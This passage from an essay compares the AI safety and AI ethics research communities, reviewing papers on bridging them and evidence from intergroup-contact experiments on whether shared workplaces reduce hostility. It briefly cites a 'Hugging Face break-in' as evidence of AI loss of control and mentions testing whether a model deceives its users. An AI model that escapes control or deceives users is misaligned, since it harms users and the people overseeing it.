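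In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They argued that people used them for four different things at once, each a matter of degree. Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom led, and Whittlestone worked at CFI.

| Dimension | The choice researchers face |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's AI systems, or much more advanced ones |
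| Impacts | Immediate effects on society, or effects much further ahead |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems, or more speculative ones |
| Extremity | Effects of any size, or mainly the very large ones |

The first two are different ideas of what "long-term" means, and the other two are reasons for choosing a subject. Separating them reveals questions that the old labels obscure. For example, an algorithm in use now could entrench inequality for generations. This combination of a present capability and a long-term impact has no obvious place in a debate between people who study current bias and those who study future superintelligence.

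Prunkl and Whittlestone used the first two dimensions to map research groups. They placed AI Now, an American institute, among those studying the immediate effects of current systems. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI looked mostly at the distant effects of both current and advanced systems, while CFI covered a much wider range. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own research on the medium- and long-term effects of current or somewhat better systems because others had neglected those effects.

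The unsigned University of Cambridge essay *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes a similar case for looking five to fifteen years ahead. A technology's effects are hard to predict before people have developed it and hard to change once they are obvious. Focusing on the medium term might allow researchers to foresee problems while there is still time to act.

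The labels had also led people to misunderstand what they disagreed about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni concluded that superhuman AI was no threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom had not assumed it would arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpreted the disagreement as being about whether work on the danger was important and feasible now.

Clearer terms can end that kind of misunderstanding, but some disagreements will remain. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that the most extreme dangers tend to be less certain, and that this tension may be a central cause of the divide. Two researchers who place a project at the same point on all four scales may still disagree about whether to fund it. One might think that the worst-off people alive today should be helped first, while the other gives equal weight to people not yet born.

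The dimensions also leave out power. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously, but they want the debate to concentrate on accountability instead of artificial general intelligence and "longtermist abstractions". They think extreme claims about superintelligence weaken the governance of AI. Their quarrel with safety research is therefore not mainly about the timing or size of harms, and a better map of research topics would not resolve it.

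The four dimensions have nevertheless remained more useful than the labels they replaced. In 2020 loss of control was a speculative problem of future systems. Since incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, some of the evidence is at the certain end of the scale, so calling the subject "long-term" is now misleading.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas asked what the two communities could still do if deep disagreement persisted. Maas was a researcher at CSER, and Stix was a doctoral student at Eindhoven who also coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law. People who make such an agreement decide what to do without agreeing on why, as supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

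Stix and Maas recommend this when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, an ethics researcher might support a law restricting hidden systems that shape what people see and believe, because it would protect privacy and prevent companies from manipulating their customers. A safety researcher might support the same law for fear that one generation could use such systems to make its values permanent. Neither has to persuade the other. Stix and Maas suggest similar agreements on disinformation, military AI and the publication of research that others could misuse.

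They argue that a divided field loses influence, and give three historical examples. A public quarrel between two scientists in 2003 reduced nanotechnology to a caricature. Biologists and lawyers who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on standards for genetic engineering, and a network of scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Three selected cases cannot establish a rule, and the last is a doubtful example of agreement without shared reasons, since those scientists had developed a common understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked.

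Stix and Maas list the weaknesses of their proposal. An early agreement might cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. A careless agreement might produce only a vague principle, such as "develop AI responsibly", which hides the dispute and changes nothing. Such an agreement might also be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits.

Brittleness is the most serious of these problems, as the EU's Code of Practice illustrates. People with different priorities could all support its first draft, but they disagreed about the meaning of "systemic" once the drafters shortened the list of risks. An agreement that leaves out the parties' reasons works best when nobody has to choose between their concerns. Both sides can support a law against hidden manipulation, but a research budget or a list of four mandatory risks cannot satisfy them equally.

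### How far the work mixed

These papers are some evidence of mixing, but they came from a small circle. Stix and Maas thank Baum, Prunkl, Whittlestone, Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the DeepMind safety researcher Rohin Shah for comments. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's two-page article, the most direct collaboration between the two centres, began with an invitation from a journal, according to CSER. Sharing a university probably made it easier to accept the invitation together, but one article by two directors is little evidence that their staff collaborated.

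The subjects people study provide better evidence. In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin, another CSER researcher, helped to write a report on threats to informed decision-making in democracies. Its subject, the spread of false information, concerns ethics researchers as much as it does people who fear that a misinformed society would handle a catastrophe badly. Amadae, CSER's current director, works mainly on nuclear war, climate change and AI's effect on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, but has also developed a computer simulation of how patterns of systemic discrimination can arise, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

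CFI has moved further towards justice and global inequality. Its executive director, Rachel Adams, founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on inclusive and equitable uses of AI. According to the Globethics page *Rachel Adams*, she also co-led the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy and writes about decolonisation, gender and human rights. CFI also employs Lucius Caviola, who has studied whether ordinary people think it good to add future people to the world. That question is central to the ethics of extinction, so CFI as well as CSER works on that subject. Henry Shevlin, the philosopher whom Google DeepMind hired, is also an associate director of CFI.

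On this evidence, individuals at Cambridge combine the two agendas more than the centres do. CFI can teach courses on feminist AI or injustice without involving anyone at CSER. The institute's master's and doctoral programmes may eventually do more to combine the agendas, because students can learn both sets of ideas before joining either field.

### "Democratising Risk"

The sharpest criticism of existential-risk research came from two people within it. Carla Zoe Cremer, of FHI in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, of CSER, posted their paper on 28 December 2021. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that one set of moral beliefs has dominated the field since Bostrom helped to found it. They call it the techno-utopian approach, and it combines three positions:

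- Transhumanism holds that there is value in exploring forms of life beyond the present human one, such as enhanced people or digital minds.
- Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest total wellbeing, so an additional happy life counts in its favour whoever lives it.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations, people should choose whatever will have the best effects on the far future.

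Together these beliefs can make almost any present sacrifice look small. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. On that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save an expected ten million lives. Anyone who trusted this calculation completely would prefer that reduction to saving a million people today.

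The beliefs also affect what counts as a risk. Bostrom's definition includes anything that permanently prevents humanity from reaching technological maturity, roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree with that classification.

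Cremer and Kemp's evidence about public opinion is thin. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, 90% of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men. Neither survey covered the general public, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on what people want from the far future. They also concede that an unpopular moral view may be correct. They argue that it is risky for a field concerned with everyone's survival to rely on one unusual view while so much is uncertain.

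Cremer and Kemp link that view to funding, including that of their own employers. FHI had received money from Elon Musk and more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn had co-founded CSER, and Musk sat on its advisory board. Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of whether extinction would be bad, borrowing methods from climate science and disaster research, recruiting a wider range of people, and giving the public a say in policy. In the summary added to a 2024 reprint, they warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will do great harm.

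Cremer and Kemp asked whose values a research field was following, much as AI ethics researchers ask whose values a machine should follow. Their paper therefore brought the existential-risk and ethics agendas together, although it covers existential risk in general, not only AI.

A strong reply to this criticism is that people can fear extinction simply because it would kill everyone alive, without wanting a galaxy full of digital minds. Much of CSER's work, such as its research on volcanoes or pandemics, needs none of the three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an "ideal type" that few researchers hold in full, so it is difficult to show how much it has distorted any particular study. Public deliberation also has a weakness, since specialists are most useful for risks that most people have not yet noticed. But these points do not fully answer the complaint about definitions,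 because a definition can shape a field even if many of its members never think about where it came from.

*EA is very open to some kinds of critique and very not*, a later essay on effective altruism, recounts that the two lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors", and that several senior figures tried to stop publication. Cremer attributed this mainly to fear of offending funders, but did not know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, expressed regret and offered to help pay for further criticism. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement, Cremer, writing as CarlaZoeC, expressed annoyance that MacAskill had only then admitted it was wrong to give reforms a low priority.

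These recollections come mostly from one side and concern a network of donors and researchers more than Cambridge itself. CSER does not seem to have excluded Kemp, who was still there in 2023 and co-wrote *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) with other CSER researchers and people from organisations such as the Red Cross. The 2024 reprint appeared in an anthology alongside chapters by several CSER colleagues. The centre's last two directors, a historian and a political scientist, come from disciplines that the critics might have welcomed, but there is no sign that the paper influenced either appointment.

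### Oxford and Toronto

Oxford housed the two kinds of work in separate organisations, FHI and the Institute for Ethics in AI. FHI, which published a research agenda with a "focus on extreme risks", closed in 2024. Prunkl and Cremer both belonged to FHI, and each wrote an influential paper with someone at Cambridge. Researchers evidently do not need to share an employer to write about both agendas, and some of the closest collaborations connected with the Cambridge centres included people outside the university.

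The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society hosts both AI safety and AI ethics research. Its arrangement is, at least formally, closer than Cambridge's, which has three centres under an umbrella institute.

Cambridge is the easiest of the three to test, because its centres came under one institute on a known date, in November 2023. A researcher could count the papers that CSER and CFI staff wrote together before and after that date, and compare them with papers they wrote with colleagues elsewhere. Even a clear increase might not be due to the institute, since the two centres already shared a founder, a research programme and several friendships.

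## Does contact reduce hostility between the two groups?

Counting joint papers at Cambridge would show whether researchers at the two centres worked together more after 2023, but someone would have to ask them whether they thought better of each other's field. Social scientists have asked similar questions of many other groups, including castes in India, supporters of rival political parties, and Christians and Muslims in Iraq. They have found that contact usually reduces hostility a little, and that people warm to the individuals they meet more than to the group as a whole.

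### Allport's four conditions

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups could reduce prejudice. He expected this to happen under four conditions:

- Equal status: the groups have the same standing while they are together, even if one has more power elsewhere.
- Common goals: both groups want the same result.
- Cooperation: they work together to achieve it.
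- Support from authority: managers, the law or local custom favour the contact.

Allport warned that casual contact could mean "the more contact the more trouble". On his theory, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher who share only a canteen have little reason to revise their opinions of each other. They have more reason if they must agree on how to test a model and their manager gives their views on testing equal weight.

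Some of the early evidence came from workplaces. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) describes a study of American merchant seamen in the 1940s. The more voyages white sailors had made with black sailors, the more positive their racial attitudes were. In another study, white police officers who had worked with black colleagues objected less to taking orders from black officers. Neither finding proves that contact reduced prejudice, since the most prejudiced sailors, for example, may have avoided mixed crews.

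### How large is the effect?

Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies, covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.215, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that more contact always goes with less prejudice. This correlation accounts for about 5% of the differences in prejudice between people. The average correlation for workplaces and other organisations was almost the same, at −0.224.

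The four conditions seemed to help. In programmes designed to meet them, the average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.287, compared with −0.204 elsewhere. But contact went with lower prejudice even without them, so Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the conditions were useful but not essential. They could not separate the effects of equal status, common goals and cooperation, which tended to occur together. Programmes that had only the support of authority did as well as those that met more of the conditions.

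Only about 5% of those studies were experiments. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) therefore reviewed 27 studies that had assigned people to contact at random and measured the results at least a day after it began. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the middle of the group to a position more tolerant than about 65% of it.

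Paluck and colleagues had reasons to distrust this average. The larger experiments found smaller effects, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results have gone unpublished. The average effect in the three experiments with analysis plans published in advance was 0.016, which is practically zero. None of the experiments on race or ethnicity included anyone over 25, so they were a poor guide to how professionals behave.

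Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, tried to remove the problem by considering only preregistered experiments, and only the results their researchers had named beforehand as the most important. These 41 experiments had 39,623 participants. Contact alone improved attitudes or behaviour by 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, improved them by 0.13.

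The newest synthesis, Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* (2026), is more favourable. It combined 61 papers, registered or not, on face-to-face contact and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Among the registered experiments, the average was 0.15. It also found signs of selective publication, but the overall average stayed above zero after correcting for them.

The registered experiments are the better evidence, and their average effect is roughly 0.1. That is small, though it might still be worthwhile for an employer that has other reasons to hire both kinds of researcher. Results also vary a good deal between settings. Lowe estimated from this variation that about a quarter of future contact programmes would make relations worse.

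Half of the experiments in Lowe's review involved an hour of contact or less, but Lowe found no sign that longer contact was more effective, so years of shared work may not reduce hostility any more than these experiments did. In Norway, the army randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of training, with equal rank, common tasks and officers in charge. Those who lived with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but did not become more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live.

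### Teammates, opponents and strangers

Experiments in sport show most clearly who benefits from the warmth that contact creates. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) worked with Christian amateur footballers whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa gave each Christian team three extra players for a two-month league, randomly assigning teams to receive either Muslims or fellow Christians.

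Compared with players on all-Christian teams, Christians with Muslim teammates were:

- 13 percentage points more willing to join a mixed team the next season;
- 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize;
- 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later.

Mousa also looked for changes away from the pitch. All the players received a voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, and an invitation to a mixed social evening with families and friends. Having Muslim teammates made no detectable difference to whether players went to the restaurant or the evening. Nor did it make them more comfortable with Muslims as neighbours. They had become friendlier to Muslim footballers, including some from other teams, but apparently not to Muslims in general.

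In an earlier experiment described in the 2025 review, Lowe organised cricket leagues in India that allowed a comparison between teammates and opponents. Lowe randomly assigned each man to play with members of his own caste or of other castes, and also randomly assigned the teams' opponents. Men whose teammates all came from other castes later chose roughly 50% more players from other castes for a future match. They also made friends and traded with men from other castes who had not been on their team, though these effects were weaker and did not extend beyond the village's social network.

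Playing against other castes had no such benefit. VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* summarises the result as less friendship and trade between castes, but Lowe's own review describes the negative effects as imprecise. The safer conclusion is that men benefited from having teammates from other castes, but not opponents.

Lowe also paid some teams for their joint performance and others for each man's own performance. Players in the second group had a reason to compete with their teammates, but they benefited just as much from contact. Once people share a goal, some rivalry within the team may do little harm. This is mildly encouraging for researchers who share a project but compete for promotion or computing time.

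Lowe also describes an experiment in an Indian factory, which is closer to the situation of colleagues. Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Some teams did assembly-line work that required constant coordination, while others did tasks that workers could do almost alone. Mixing made the closely coordinated teams less productive, but those were also the only teams in which it tended to improve Hindus' attitudes towards Muslims. If the same is true of researchers, sharing an employer will do little to improve relations between the fields unless people also share a project, and the shared project may be slower and more annoying than working apart.

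### Why liking a colleague may not extend to the field

Lowe found that contact had a smaller effect on attitudes to the whole group than on attitudes measured in a way that included the people participants had met. The difference was 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations in experiments that measured both. Its size is uncertain, because Pettigrew and Tropp had found almost no difference and Clochard found that contact improved both kinds of attitude. Lowe's method is stronger in that it compares results within the same experiment, but only a dozen comparisons were available.

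People may treat a likeable acquaintance as an exception to their view of a group. An ethics researcher might conclude that the alignment researcher at the next desk is thoughtful and cares about discrimination, unlike the rest of the field. Psychologists therefore stress that the acquaintance should seem typical of the group, and that people should remain aware of the group while they get to know its members.

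Another explanation is that people meet too few members of the other group to change their opinion of the group as a whole. In half the interventions Lowe reviewed, participants met only one member. A 2024 experiment in India, which VoxDev describes, compared brief contact with many people to sustained contact with one person. Meeting many people corrected mistaken beliefs about the group, while getting to know one person created social and economic ties. Neither kind of contact fully changed attitudes to the wider group.

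Sharing a workplace helps researchers form ties with people in the other group, but it is less likely to introduce them to a broad sample of that group. Anthropic's societal-impacts researchers can get to know many safety researchers, but only ones who chose to work at the same company. They will learn less about safety researchers at universities, or about the donors and web forums that many critics of AI safety have in mind.

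### When contact does harm

Contact can also increase hostility. Paluck and colleagues cite an American experiment in which railway commuters became more prejudiced after seeing Spanish speakers on station platforms but not talking to them. Pettigrew and Tropp warn that contact can increase animosity if an authority promotes it while the groups are competing or have unequal status. A manager could create these conditions by telling two teams to collaborate and then making them compete for one budget.

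Even well-designed contact occasionally has odd results. Lowe describes a 12-week support programme for young people in Lebanon that randomly assigned Lebanese and Syrian participants to mixed or separate classes. Those in mixed classes expressed less prejudice two weeks after the classes ended, but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The researchers suggested that the participants had already had enough contact with the other group. Similarly, a safety researcher who spends all week in meetings with ethicists might think well of them but still skip their seminar.

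Friendly contact can also mislead the weaker group. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) assigned participants to a less powerful group or a more powerful one, which would later distribute credits towards a university course. The two groups first talked about either what they had in common or how they differed. After talking about what they had in common, members of the weaker group had a better opinion of the powerful group, paid less attention to the inequality, and expected a fairer share of the credits. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Irony of Harmony*, the powerful group favoured its own members after either conversation.

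Saguy and colleagues then surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those who had more positive contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer, and people who saw Jews as fairer were less supportive of social change. The survey cannot show that the contact came first or caused these attitudes.

Later research suggests the wider effect is weak. Reimer and Sengupta's *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (2022) combined 98 studies of disadvantaged groups, with 213,085 participants. People who had more contact with the advantaged group perceived less injustice and were less inclined to protest or support policies to correct it, but the correlations were only −0.06 or −0.07. They disappeared once the analysis accounted for bad experiences. Unpleasant contact may be what moves people to demand change, and people with many pleasant contacts tend to have less of it.

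The laboratory experiment with course credits nevertheless shows a mistake that colleagues could make. A small ethics team that gets on well with the safety researchers who control most of the computing budget might not ask for a written guarantee of its share, and then have no agreement to enforce when money is short. An employer's claim that its teams get on well is therefore not evidence that it treats them fairly.

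### A common identity or separate professions

Employers can try to improve relations by giving everyone a common identity, or by keeping the two groups distinct and making them depend on each other. A hospital ward manager, for example, might tell doctors and social workers that they are all carers, or might ask the doctors to decide when a patient is well enough to leave and the social workers to decide whether the patient's home is suitable. With separate roles, each profession contributes something the other cannot, and a doctor who comes to respect a social worker remains aware of that colleague's profession.

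Mousa's study of footballers shows that a stronger common identity can leave prejudice unchanged. Christians who had played with Muslims scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on an index of national unity, mainly because they agreed more strongly that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups was arbitrary. But they were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslims for Christian suffering as much as before. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company might come to believe that the split between safety and ethics is artificial but still have a low opinion of people on the other side.

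A common identity can also hide a conflict of interest, as it did in the experiment with course credits. The researchers who ran it recommend discussing both what the groups share and what is unfair between them. In an AI company, this might mean agreeing that everyone wants a model to be safe to release and openly discussing which team can delay the release.

Separate roles have a different weakness, which is that nobody may take responsibility for problems that involve both fairness and alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against dividing the work this way, but they also doubt that the two communities should merge, since researchers who keep their own ways of thinking can pursue different lines of inquiry. A reasonable compromise is a shared project with named roles. For example, a safety researcher could be responsible for finding out whether a model deceives its users, and an ethics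 researcher for finding out which users it harms most. Both would have to sign the same conclusion. Neither the football nor the factory experiment tested this kind of arrangement among professionals, so it remains a proposal.

### The conditions in the six cases

The available facts allow only a rough comparison of the six cases with Allport's conditions.

| Employer | Equal status | Common goals | Cooperation | Support from authority |
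|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unknown | Partly: both fields helped to evaluate Gemini | Yes among the authors of the joint 2024 reports; otherwise unknown | Mixed: Google moved responsibility staff into the laboratory in 2024 and decided to move a responsibility team out in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Doubtful: the small Societal Impacts team relies on others to change Claude | Partly: both study and try to improve Claude's behaviour | Yes: on election misuse and on monitoring with Clio | Yes, though most of the team said they lacked time and staff |
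| Microsoft | Unknown | Partly: both help to test products | Unknown: no known joint project with specialists in loss of control | Mixed: Microsoft closed Ethics and Society but kept FATE and STAC |
| British and American institutes | Britain: equal titles for two research directors in 2024. US: different kinds of job | Britain: partly, in studying how AI could manipulate people. US: unknown | Britain: some, mainly on security questions. US: unknown | Weak: Britain dropped bias from the remit, and the US dropped both fields' usual terms |
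| EU AI Office | Unknown | Yes: the safety and legal units enforce the same Act | Unknown | Partly: the Act covers both subjects, but the Code makes only some safety risks mandatory |
| Cambridge | Unknown | Partly: the centres have run a joint programme | Some: the programme and a few joint papers | Yes: the university put the centres under one institute |

No employer clearly meets all four conditions, and equal status is the hardest to judge from outside. Such judgements are difficult even for planned experiments. Clochard asked members of the public and a language model to rate how well the experiments met the conditions, and found that none fully met any of them. Experiments with stronger support from authority tended to have larger effects, while those with clearer common goals tended to have smaller ones. The second result is surprising and may reflect which experiments people chose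 to write up. It conflicts with the results of Lowe's cricket leagues, which tested common goals directly.

Meeting all four conditions would therefore not guarantee good relations. Lowe found that face-to-face programmes that met all four did no better than the rest. But when researchers varied one condition at random, having that condition usually helped. In a Mexican experiment, supporters of rival parties worked together in pairs on a ten-minute task. Some pairs learned that both partners' answers would count equally, and others that only one partner's would count. Both kinds of pairs became more tolerant at first, but the increase lasted only among the equal pairs.

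Some of the six employers also may not bring the two communities into contact at all. Anthropic staffed its societal-impacts team mostly with technical and behavioural researchers, and the EU AI Office seems to have put engineers beside lawyers more than beside social scientists. Good relations among colleagues who never belonged to opposing camps would not show whether contact reduces hostility between those camps.

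### Prejudice, beliefs and money

Contact theory is about prejudice, which is only part of this dispute. Some of the hostility does rest on stereotypes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention the ideas that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism and that ethics researchers deny what AI can do. Working together could easily correct these beliefs, because colleagues can tell each other what they actually think.

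Other disagreements would remain after the two groups talked. Two people can understand each other fully and still differ about how likely a catastrophe is, or whether preventing it matters more than helping people whom a biased system has refused a loan. Similarly, sharing a room with immigrants taught the Norwegian recruits something about how hard immigrants worked, which they could see for themselves, but did not change their view of what immigration did for the country.

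Experiments with supporters of rival parties are probably the closest comparison, because party divisions also involve beliefs and priorities. In one American study, Democrats and Republicans discussed the 2020 election with each other online. Three days later, their animosity towards the other party was 0.36 standard deviations lower than that of people who had written about the election by themselves. Lowe found larger effects in online experiments generally, and suggests that people may be less anxious online or may give the answers they think the researchers want. But people can dislike the other party less and still vote against it, and safety and ethics researchers might likewise stop insulting each other but continue to disagree.

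The two groups also compete for resources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. Friendship between the groups does not increase a budget, though it might make people more willing to compromise over one. Contact experiments seldom test that. Employers can reduce this source of conflict directly by funding both kinds of work separately, without waiting for attitudes to change.

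Less confrontation is not always an improvement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that confrontation can reveal whose evidence a field treats as authoritative and which research its funders consider worthwhile. Such criticism is valuable even when it is unwelcome. Anyone measuring the effects of a shared workplace should therefore distinguish contempt for the other side from disagreement with it, because a drop in both might only mean that staff have learned to keep quiet.

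### The people who take these jobs

People who join a mixed workplace may already be friendlier to the other group than those who stay away. Paluck and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of selection effect can explain why contact and tolerance are correlated outside experiments.

Imagine 500 ethics researchers who rate their warmth towards safety researchers from 0 to 100. Half are friendly and give a rating of 70, and half are wary and give 30. Of the 100 who join companies that also employ safety researchers, 80 are friendly and 20 are wary. Of the 400 who work elsewhere, 170 are friendly and 230 are wary.

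- Average at mixed companies: (80 × 70 + 20 × 30) ÷ 100 = 62
- Average elsewhere: (170 × 70 + 230 × 30) ÷ 400 = 47

A survey would find a gap of 15 points, although nobody had changed their mind. If ten of the wary researchers left the mixed companies within a year, the average among those who remained would rise from 62 to almost 66, again without anyone changing their mind. A company that surveyed its staff each year could easily mistake these departures for an improvement in attitudes.

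In this invented population, one standard deviation is 20 points. If contact had an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, roughly what the registered experiments suggest, it would raise the average at the mixed companies by two points. The gap would then be 17 points, 15 of them due to selection.

Real selection might be weaker than this. Pettigrew and Tropp found a stronger link between contact and lower prejudice (−0.280) in studies where people had no choice about the contact than in studies where they had some or full choice, so selection cannot explain all the benefits of contact in general. But hardly anyone is forced to work at an AI company, and researchers can leave one more easily than recruits can leave an army.

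### Measuring attitudes before and after

None of the main studies of the two communities measured attitudes before and after people worked together. Two of them analysed only papers. Bo and colleagues came closest because they questioned researchers from both fields, but the survey ratings they reported were of AI's risks rather than the other community, and they did not follow people from one job to another.

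The six cases provide only scattered remarks. A Cambridge researcher said her centre was free of tribalism, and anonymous employees of NIST reportedly objected to an alignment researcher who had not yet arrived. These people were in very different situations, and nobody asked them again later.

For a better study, several employers could recruit volunteers from both fields for three-month projects to evaluate AI models. They would randomly assign each person to either a mixed team or one from the volunteer's own field, with the same kind of task, time and pay. Volunteers may be friendlier than average, but random assignment would spread the friendly ones about evenly between the two kinds of team.

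The researchers would survey everyone before telling them their team, at the end of the project, and a year later. They would need to measure several things separately:

- warmth towards the colleagues they had met, and towards the other field as a whole;
- beliefs about the other field that researchers can check, such as how many of its members hold a particular view;
- how they would divide a fixed research budget between the two fields;
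- behaviour, such as whom they invite to review a paper or join the next project.

If the two groups grew warmer toward each other but divided the budget as before, contact would have reduced hostility without settling the dispute over priorities. The researchers could also randomly vary one of Allport's conditions by giving both fields an equal vote on the final report in some mixed teams and letting one field decide in others. They would keep everyone in the study, including people who left their team or employer, so that departures could not create a false improvement.

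The main difficulty is finding enough people for an experiment. A simple experiment needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual significance level. Roytburg and Miller's network of repeat authors contained only 4,564 people. Adjusting for each person's first survey might halve the number needed, but it would rise again because colleagues on the same team influence one another. An experiment with about 100 people in each group could reliably detect only an effect as large as the 0.39 that Paluck and colleagues found.

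A realistic first study would focus on attitudes to colleagues, where effects are usually larger, and combine results from several employers. It could also begin with short online conversations between safety and ethics researchers, like those in the experiments with Democrats and Republicans. These would cost much less than three-month projects, but they would test the effect of a first meeting, not of working together.

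Employers could also learn from their own reorganisations by surveying staff before and after them. Before Google moved its responsibility team out of DeepMind in 2026, it could have asked the staff who were leaving and the researchers who were staying what they thought of each other, then asked them again a year later. This would have been weaker evidence than an experiment because Google did not choose the team at random, but it would have followed the same people through a change they had not chosen.

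## Unequal status and resources within one employer

Equal status was the hardest of Allport's conditions to judge in the six cases because employers publish so little about it. Job titles are a poor guide, since a safety team and an ethics team can have leaders of the same rank even when only one team gets the computers it asks for. The teams are easier to compare on things that someone could count or look up.

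| Measure | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Headcount | Staff and funded vacancies in each field |
| Computing power | The chips each team requests and receives |
| Pay | Salary and shares for people with similar experience |
| Job security | How often the employer closes each kind of team, and whether its members keep their jobs |
| Access to unreleased models | How early each team can test a model, and under what restrictions |
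| Power to delay a launch | Who can stop a release, and who can only advise against it |
| Freedom to publish | How many papers managers block or alter |
| Reporting line | How many managers stand between a team and the chief executive, and what else they are responsible for |

A team can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. For example, an ethicist may earn a large salary but have no say over a launch.

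### Headcount, pay, access and publishing

The most direct comparison of headcount is at the EU AI Office, which has 38 people in AI Safety and 34 in Regulation and Compliance. But Regulation and Compliance does many kinds of legal work, so the number who deal with discrimination may be far lower. Anthropic's societal-impacts team has nine people, and it would be useful to compare that with the number of alignment researchers.

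Anthropic advertises high salaries for that team. To learn whether it pays alignment researchers more, one would need to see its offers to people with similar experience, including any shares.

Before its 2026 transfer, Google's responsibility team made the clearest complaint about access to unreleased models. The team worked on both safety and ethics, so any loss of access would affect both kinds of work.

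Anthropic's power to approve papers by its societal-impacts team does not in itself put that team at a disadvantage to safety researchers, since a company has at least as much reason to vet a safety paper on how to bypass its model's safeguards. A fair test would count the papers that managers blocked or changed in each field, which only insiders could do.

There is more to go on for the other four measures, though most of the evidence describes one field at a time.

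### What responsible-AI staff have told interviewers

Much of the research on the standing of ethics staff relies on interviews. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, including lawyers, about how a company's structure helps or hinders responsible AI. Some worked alone on the subject and others in larger teams. A later review lists the paper among studies that found responsible AI jobs fragile and short of resources.

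Ali, Smart and Christin (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied technology workers whose task was to build ethics into products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to express ethical improvements in the metrics companies used to set goals. A company could therefore have an ethics policy that changed little about its products. People who raised problems took on great personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. For example, an engineer who asks for another month of testing may be remembered for delaying the launch.

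Some of this has since improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier ones, fairness testing usually depended on a few enthusiasts or followed a public scandal. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs and routine tests, and some companies now include documentation in their staff's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

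Resources have not kept up. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues found reports of severely understaffed teams and of insecure jobs for designers, user researchers and policy specialists. Managers often push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Staff may have to fit their tests into a product team's timetable, which leaves time for only a superficial bias check.

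*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an interview study of professionals' experience of AI bias, found emotional and moral fatigue among those whose standards conflicted with their employer's incentives. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) describes work that managers may not notice and that is not shared equally, such as the effort of raising a concern while still seeming a "good" colleague.

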